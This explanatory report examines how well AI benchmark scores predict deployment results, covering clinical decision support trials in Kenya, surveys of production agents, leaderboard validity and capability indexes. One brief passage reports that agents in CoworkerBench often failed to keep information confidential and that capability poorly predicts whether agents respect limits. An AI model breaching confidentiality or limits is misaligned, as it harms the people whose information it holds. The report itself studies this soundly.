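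*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Because this measure of AI's usefulness at work depends on benchmark scores, contamination or benchmark-specific tuning could distort it too.

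### AI Consult at Penda Health

One of the best-documented successful deployments is at Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit. A green mark means the tool found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice. Clinicians must read a red warning before continuing, but they still make every decision.

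*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

The study reports the relative reduction in errors, R, and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, N. The error rate without the tool is therefore 1 / (N × R). For diagnosis, N was 18.1 and R was 16%, so the rate was about 35%. The table gives the rates for the main period (March and April) and compares the reductions with those in the first month.

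| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction, main period | Relative reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 16.7% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's benchmark scores were the same in both periods, so they could not have predicted the difference in errors.

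### What the clinics changed

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda's staff therefore made the new version run automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the record. They had considered waiting until the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change.

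The staff also reduced unnecessary red warnings. At first the tool raised more warnings about missing details of a patient's history than clinicians in a busy clinic could act on. During the first month, staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool responded too slowly when many people used it at once, another problem that testing had missed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

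From March, Penda appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and told clinicians how their responses to red warnings compared with their peers'. It also asked them to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards, when advice would come too late. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded warnings but did not display them. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

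These changes probably explain much of the improvement after the first month, though the margins of error for the two periods overlap. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors rated only written records, so some of the gain may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance.

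### Did the patients recover?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls this one of the first randomised trials of generative AI to test this. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics worked with or without the tool, and experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

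Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for the groups' uneven spread across clinics and for differences between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the interval runs from a 45% cut to an 8% increase. The trial therefore didn't establish a benefit, and Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

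The tool again improved the records. The odds that a clinician recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with it, and the result for treatment plans was similar. Patients' outcomes may have changed so little partly because most mistakes do no harm within two weeks. Doctors found treatment errors in about half of visits in the earlier study, but treatment failed for only about one patient in 50 in the trial. There were only 196 failures, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

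Clinicians also did not use much of the advice. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 outputs with red warnings to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. Members of the public in the Oxford trial also did not use much of the information they got from the models.

Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinician credited AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. One case can't show how often this happens, but a trial that counts only early treatment failures would probably miss such a benefit.

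Medical researchers have also begun to compare AI systems with each other. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which ran in the United States until May 2026, compares an ordinary chatbot with agents designed to prepare patients for an appointment. Like METR's pilot, it can show which system helps more, but not whether patients would have done as well without either.

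### How companies run agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents for real users and a survey of the makers of 86 deployed systems, including pilots, all carried out between April and November 2025. Of the agents surveyed, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Most of the teams interviewed had also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that handles insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks.

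Short runs limit the damage from an unreliable model. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, it will complete 10 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, but 50 steps only 36% of the time. Some companies also let agents read live systems but not change them, or have them test changes in an isolated copy first.

Of the 31 survey respondents who said how they checked their systems, 74% relied on human reviewers and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside human review. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own and depended on user feedback, monitoring, or trials comparing one version with another. Several said that a suitable test would take months to build, or that their clients' needs differed too much. A mistake by the insurance agent might become apparent only when a patient's approval is delayed.

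Deployment can go better than benchmark scores suggest. A benchmark usually counts a task as failed if the agent can't finish it alone, but a company can still profit from that agent if an employee catches the mistake cheaply. Teams told Pan and colleagues that agents which took minutes to respond were still ten times faster than people. AI Consult only had to catch some of the errors that Penda's staff missed to be useful, so it didn't need to be a better clinician than they were.

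The teams themselves reported the tenfold figure. Pan and colleagues deliberately studied successful systems and recruited partly through their own professional networks, and only some companies allowed their staff to take part. The study therefore shows how some working agents operate, but not how often companies try agents and give up. The step counts may also be out of date, since models can now work alone for much longer.

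*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) is newer but narrower, and combines interviews with a survey of 80 people who build agents for software engineering. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about the challenges of the work and how effective various practices were. Like the earlier survey, it reports practitioners' accounts and does not measure what their agents did.

### Where the "37% gap" came from

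A widely repeated figure, a 37% gap between agents' performance in the laboratory and in production, is not supported by the source that Mehta (2025) cites for it. *Beyond Accuracy* states the figure three times and attributes it to a report from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, but gives the wrong authors. That report, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das et al., 2024), contains no production data.

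Shu and colleagues compared a team of specialised agents under a supervisor with a single agent that had all the same tools. They wrote 30 scenarios each for travel planning, mortgages and software development. They used one language model to simulate the user, another to simulate the results of the agents' actions, and GPT-4o to judge whether each conversation had met its goals.

| Area | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference |
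|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Software development | 90% | 53% | 37 points |

The 37 is the largest of the three differences, 90 minus 53. It compares two ways of arranging agents in the same simulation, on 30 software scenarios. The report describes it as a drop of "up to 37%" when a single agent does the work. Mehta cites success rates of 90% for teams and 53–60% for single agents, omitting the 80% on mortgages, and then presents the 37% as a separate finding about production. Mehta most likely misread the report, and the figure does not measure how much performance falls in deployment.

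Mehta proposes a score that combines accuracy with cost, speed, reliability and compliance with rules. Fifteen specialists reviewed the agents' results on 40 tasks and rated how ready the agents seemed for deployment. Mehta reports that the score predicts these ratings, which the paper calls "production success", with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. Mehta did not measure what happened when companies used the agents either.

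## Do benchmark scores predict results elsewhere?

People use benchmark scores to forecast how often a system will succeed at work (level), which of several systems will do best (ranking), and how fast AI is improving (trend). A benchmark can predict one of these well and another poorly.

### Level and ranking

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

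A ranking can survive an error of that size. Suppose agent A scores 85% on a benchmark, agent B scores 70%, and both do 30 points worse at work. The benchmark is a poor guide to how often either will succeed, but A is still 15 points ahead. If s is each agent's score and d is the number of points it loses at work, A stays ahead as long as

s_A − s_B > d_A − d_B

Benchmark scores are more reliable for separating strong agents from weak ones than for ranking close rivals. If agent A leads agent B by 15 points on a benchmark, the lead disappears elsewhere only if A's score drops by at least 15 points more than B's, while a 2-point lead is easily lost. In the WorkWorlds study, three agents kept their overall order when they had to search a whole company's files, but their scores were at least 5 points apart.

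### Adjusting a score for a different mix of tasks

A firm can correct a forecast of level by reweighting the score to match its own mix of tasks. An agent that succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 40% of messy ones scores 80% on a benchmark where 80% of the tasks are routine. If only 40% of the firm's work is routine, the forecast becomes

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%.

The calculation requires separate results for each type of task, which a single published score doesn't provide. It also assumes that the firm's messy tasks are about as hard as the benchmark's. The adjusted score is less precise than the original because it relies most on the type of task the benchmark has fewest of. With 100 tasks, 20 of them messy, the standard error is about 3.5 points for the original score and 6.7 points for the adjusted one.

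Reweighting fails if the benchmark has no examples of a condition found in deployment, because there is no success rate to reweight. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHMForge, a benchmark for industrial equipment maintenance. An agent passed 80.6% of its tasks when the requests were precise, but 48.6% when they were vague, as a machine operator's might be. If half of a plant's requests are vague, the agent should succeed on about 65% of all requests. Someone who had tested only precise requests could say only that the overall rate was between 40%, if the agent failed every vague request, and 90%, if it passed them all.

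Many organisational constraints also make reweighting harder because they change success rates on tasks already in the mix, rather than adding new types of task. For example, a rule that a manager must approve every purchase changes the agent's chance of success on all purchasing tasks, including those that the benchmark counts as routine.

### The 149-team competition

Patel, who works at IBM, and his co-authors argue that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. They use the term for the correlation between a ranking on one set of tasks and a ranking on another. They propose three versions of the second set: held-back tasks of the same kind, tasks about other equipment, and reworded tasks. Their proposed score for a configuration c of an agent is

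PV(c) = αȲ − βσ − γ·IQR

where Ȳ is its average score, σ measures how much its rank changes between the three checks, and IQR measures how uneven its scores are across tasks. They have not yet chosen the weights α, β and γ or tested whether the formula works.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition with 149 registered teams. Teams improved agents for industrial maintenance by changing either how the agent planned its work or how it carried out a fixed plan. They could see their scores on 11 public tasks, and the organisers then tested each team's best entry on 11 hidden ones. The table compares the results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

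| | Planning track | Execution track |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.1% |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In the planning track, scores fell by 11 points but the ranking mostly stayed the same. The ranking changed much more in the execution track, even though the average score barely moved. The public leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

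The narrow range of entrants could easily explain the −0.13. Every team had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B, and execution teams also had to keep the same planning prompt and specialist agents. Most of the execution programs that the researchers could examine were variations on one idea, which was to catch bad intermediate results and recover from them. Meanwhile, one task was worth 9 points, and a score of 55% on 11 tasks has a standard error of about 15 points. If the spread of the teams' real abilities is σ_T and the spread due to chance is σ_C, the expected correlation between two equally good tests is

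σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_C²)

With a real spread of 5 points and a chance spread of 15, this is only 5² / (5² + 15²) = 25 / 250 = 0.10. Both spreads are rough figures, and the chance spread would be smaller because all teams faced the same tasks. But the organisers also chose each team's best public result, and a lucky entry is less likely to do as well the second time.

With 13 teams, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to +0.45. The competition analysis concludes that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance, but Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues call the result "suggestive only", which is more reasonable. The planning track, with the same model and number of tasks, had a clear positive correlation, perhaps because its entries differed more in quality.

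The hidden tasks were also very different from real deployment. One public task was to find information about Chiller 6, and its hidden counterpart was to find the same information about Chiller 3. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data connecting rankings to outcomes such as how often operators overrule an agent.

### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

The best argument for benchmarks is that a model that does well on one usually does well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

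The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on this pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each model m has a single capability C_m and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b, and that the model's score is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise from there. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because each new test shares some models with older ones, they could compare models that had never taken the same test.

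No single number fully describes a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes general capability from the scores and names the main remaining pattern after Anthropic's models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) similarly found that two dimensions account for most of the variation in a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Its program uses these dimensions to estimate missing scores, but the estimates are unreliable for models with an unusual mix of strengths.

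### Does general capability predict results on new tasks?

Ho and colleagues tested their measure by using it to predict METR's time horizons, the length of task that each model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked its predictions on the rest. Their measure explained 85% of the variation in the time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, did worse than guessing the average, although the time horizons come largely from software tasks.

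*AI GameStore* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between models' scores on its games and Artificial Analysis' general index. The comparison covers only seven models, so the true correlation could plausibly be as low as about 0.6. Exam scores can also give some indication of how well a model will handle customer service tasks such as returns. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a combined score from two sets of exam questions, MMLU and GPQA, had a correlation of 0.60 with 20 models' success on the shop tasks in τ²-bench.

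The same exam scores did not consistently predict safety, and in CoworkerBench general capability was a poor predictor of whether agents kept information confidential. A general index may predict reasonably well whether an agent can do a new task, but only poorly whether it will respect limits while doing it.

High correlations are also easier to get when the models span several years. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which covers 757 models, measured capability had a correlation of 0.88 with release date. Any two tests on which newer models do better will therefore tend to agree. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may disagree much more about models released within a few months of each other. Buyers usually have to choose between models released that close together, so a correlation across several years of releases can exaggerate how useful an index will be.

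Evidence that does not come from tests is harder to find. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how demand for a model depends on its capability. It gets similar results with Epoch's index and with a measure built from other benchmarks, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. This suggests that the choice of benchmarks makes little difference to a general index. The study is weaker evidence that more capable models do better work, because customers may choose a model for its benchmark scores.

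### Getting it right every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency directly, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate each model's chance of getting all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

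For a question that a model answered correctly c times out of six, the estimated chance of four correct answers is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One mistake in six attempts cuts the estimate from 100% to 33%, and two cut it to 7%. Multiplying the figures for the four variants gives the result for the group.

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which requires 16 right answers in a row. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try. If its mistakes had been spread evenly and at random, it would have scored about 70% on the stricter measure (0.978^16). It scored 92.4% because it tended to fail the same few questions on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Sol was only half a point worse on a single try, but its mistakes varied more between attempts, and it scored 86.9% on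 the stricter measure.

The stricter measure therefore combines two problems. A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, or it may always fail one variant of a question it otherwise handles well. Across the 18 models, each problem accounts for about half of the lost points. An employer could learn to avoid giving an agent a type of task it always fails, but it is difficult to know what to avoid when the agent handles three variants perfectly and fails the fourth.

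Requiring consistency changed the models' scores far more than their ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when consistency was required. Yet only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places in the ranking of all 18. A single-try score may be enough to choose the best of these models but still be a poor basis for deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

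The results don't measure how often models fail at ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, so a firm that works only with text could expect fewer failures. One person working alone answered 91% of the questions correctly in their original versions, but the researchers did not ask anyone to repeat the test.

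### How fast is AI improving?

Forecasting a trend requires more of a benchmark than forecasting a ranking, because the size of each improvement matters as well as its direction. Under Ho's formula with α_b set to 1, a model that starts at 50% and gains capability one unit at a time will score 73%, then 88%, then 95%. These equal gains in capability raise its score by 23 points, then 15, then 7, so a forecaster who looked only at the scores could conclude that progress was slowing.

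The index corrects for this, but the size of its units depends on the curve the researchers chose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A different curve could keep every model in the same order while making progress look faster or slower.

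*The Price of Intelligence* tracks how the price of a given level of AI capability changes over time, using ten main benchmarks to measure capability. An audit flagged six of the ten. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of 496 models (correlation 0.998) but made the price index move more slowly. Evidence that benchmarks rank models well is therefore not enough to support a forecast of how fast AI is improving.

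Kelly and colleagues cite a study by Rabanser and others which found that agents' consistency between runs had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

### When organisations set the pace

Even an accurate forecast of AI's capabilities may be a poor forecast of its effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor et al. don't treat such obstacles as permanent, and want researchers to ask how trials could become faster.

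Suppose programming takes up 30% of the time between a request for a feature and its release, and the rest goes on discussion, review and approval. If AI made programming three times as fast, a benchmark that measured only programming would show a threefold speedup, but the total time would fall by only 20%, because 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8. Even instant programming would save only 30%.

Chen and Stratton's company records fit this account, as does the apparent improvement at Penda Health after staff changed how they used AI Consult. But two examples are too few to show what determines the pace across a whole economy.

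Kapoor and colleagues contrast their position with the view that a superintelligent AI would remove such bottlenecks. An AI that could review code as well as write it would shorten both stages, but the evidence comes mostly from organisations where people still do the reviewing. How much of the reviewing AI can take over depends partly on what Kapoor and colleagues call a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, scores could rise quickly while AI improves more slowly at open-ended work.

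### What evaluators should disclose

Recent guidance asks evaluators to publish enough detail for readers to judge what a score can be used to predict. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues want leaderboards to state how each agent organises its work, how it looks up information, how much reasoning it does and how its answers are checked. In one study they cite, changing only the way an agent organised its work raised its pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the consistency measure at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at its lowest.

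They also ask for results from several runs, hardware details, and full records of what the agents did. If a language model grades the answers, they recommend at least one check that doesn't depend on the model. On a sample of PHMForge tasks, agreement between model graders was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between people.

Tabassi and colleagues want evaluators to consider cost alongside performance, since an agent can often score higher by using more computing power. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which agents kept improving as they used more tokens, up to 50 million. A test with a much lower token limit could understate what an agent could do for someone willing to pay for more, so readers need to know the limit.

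Scoring formulas need the same openness. In the IBM competition, a measure of how closely answers matched the expected ones was supposed to count for 10% of the total. But the organisers recorded it on a scale of 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues found the error when they later analysed the results. Correcting the scale would have reversed first and second place.
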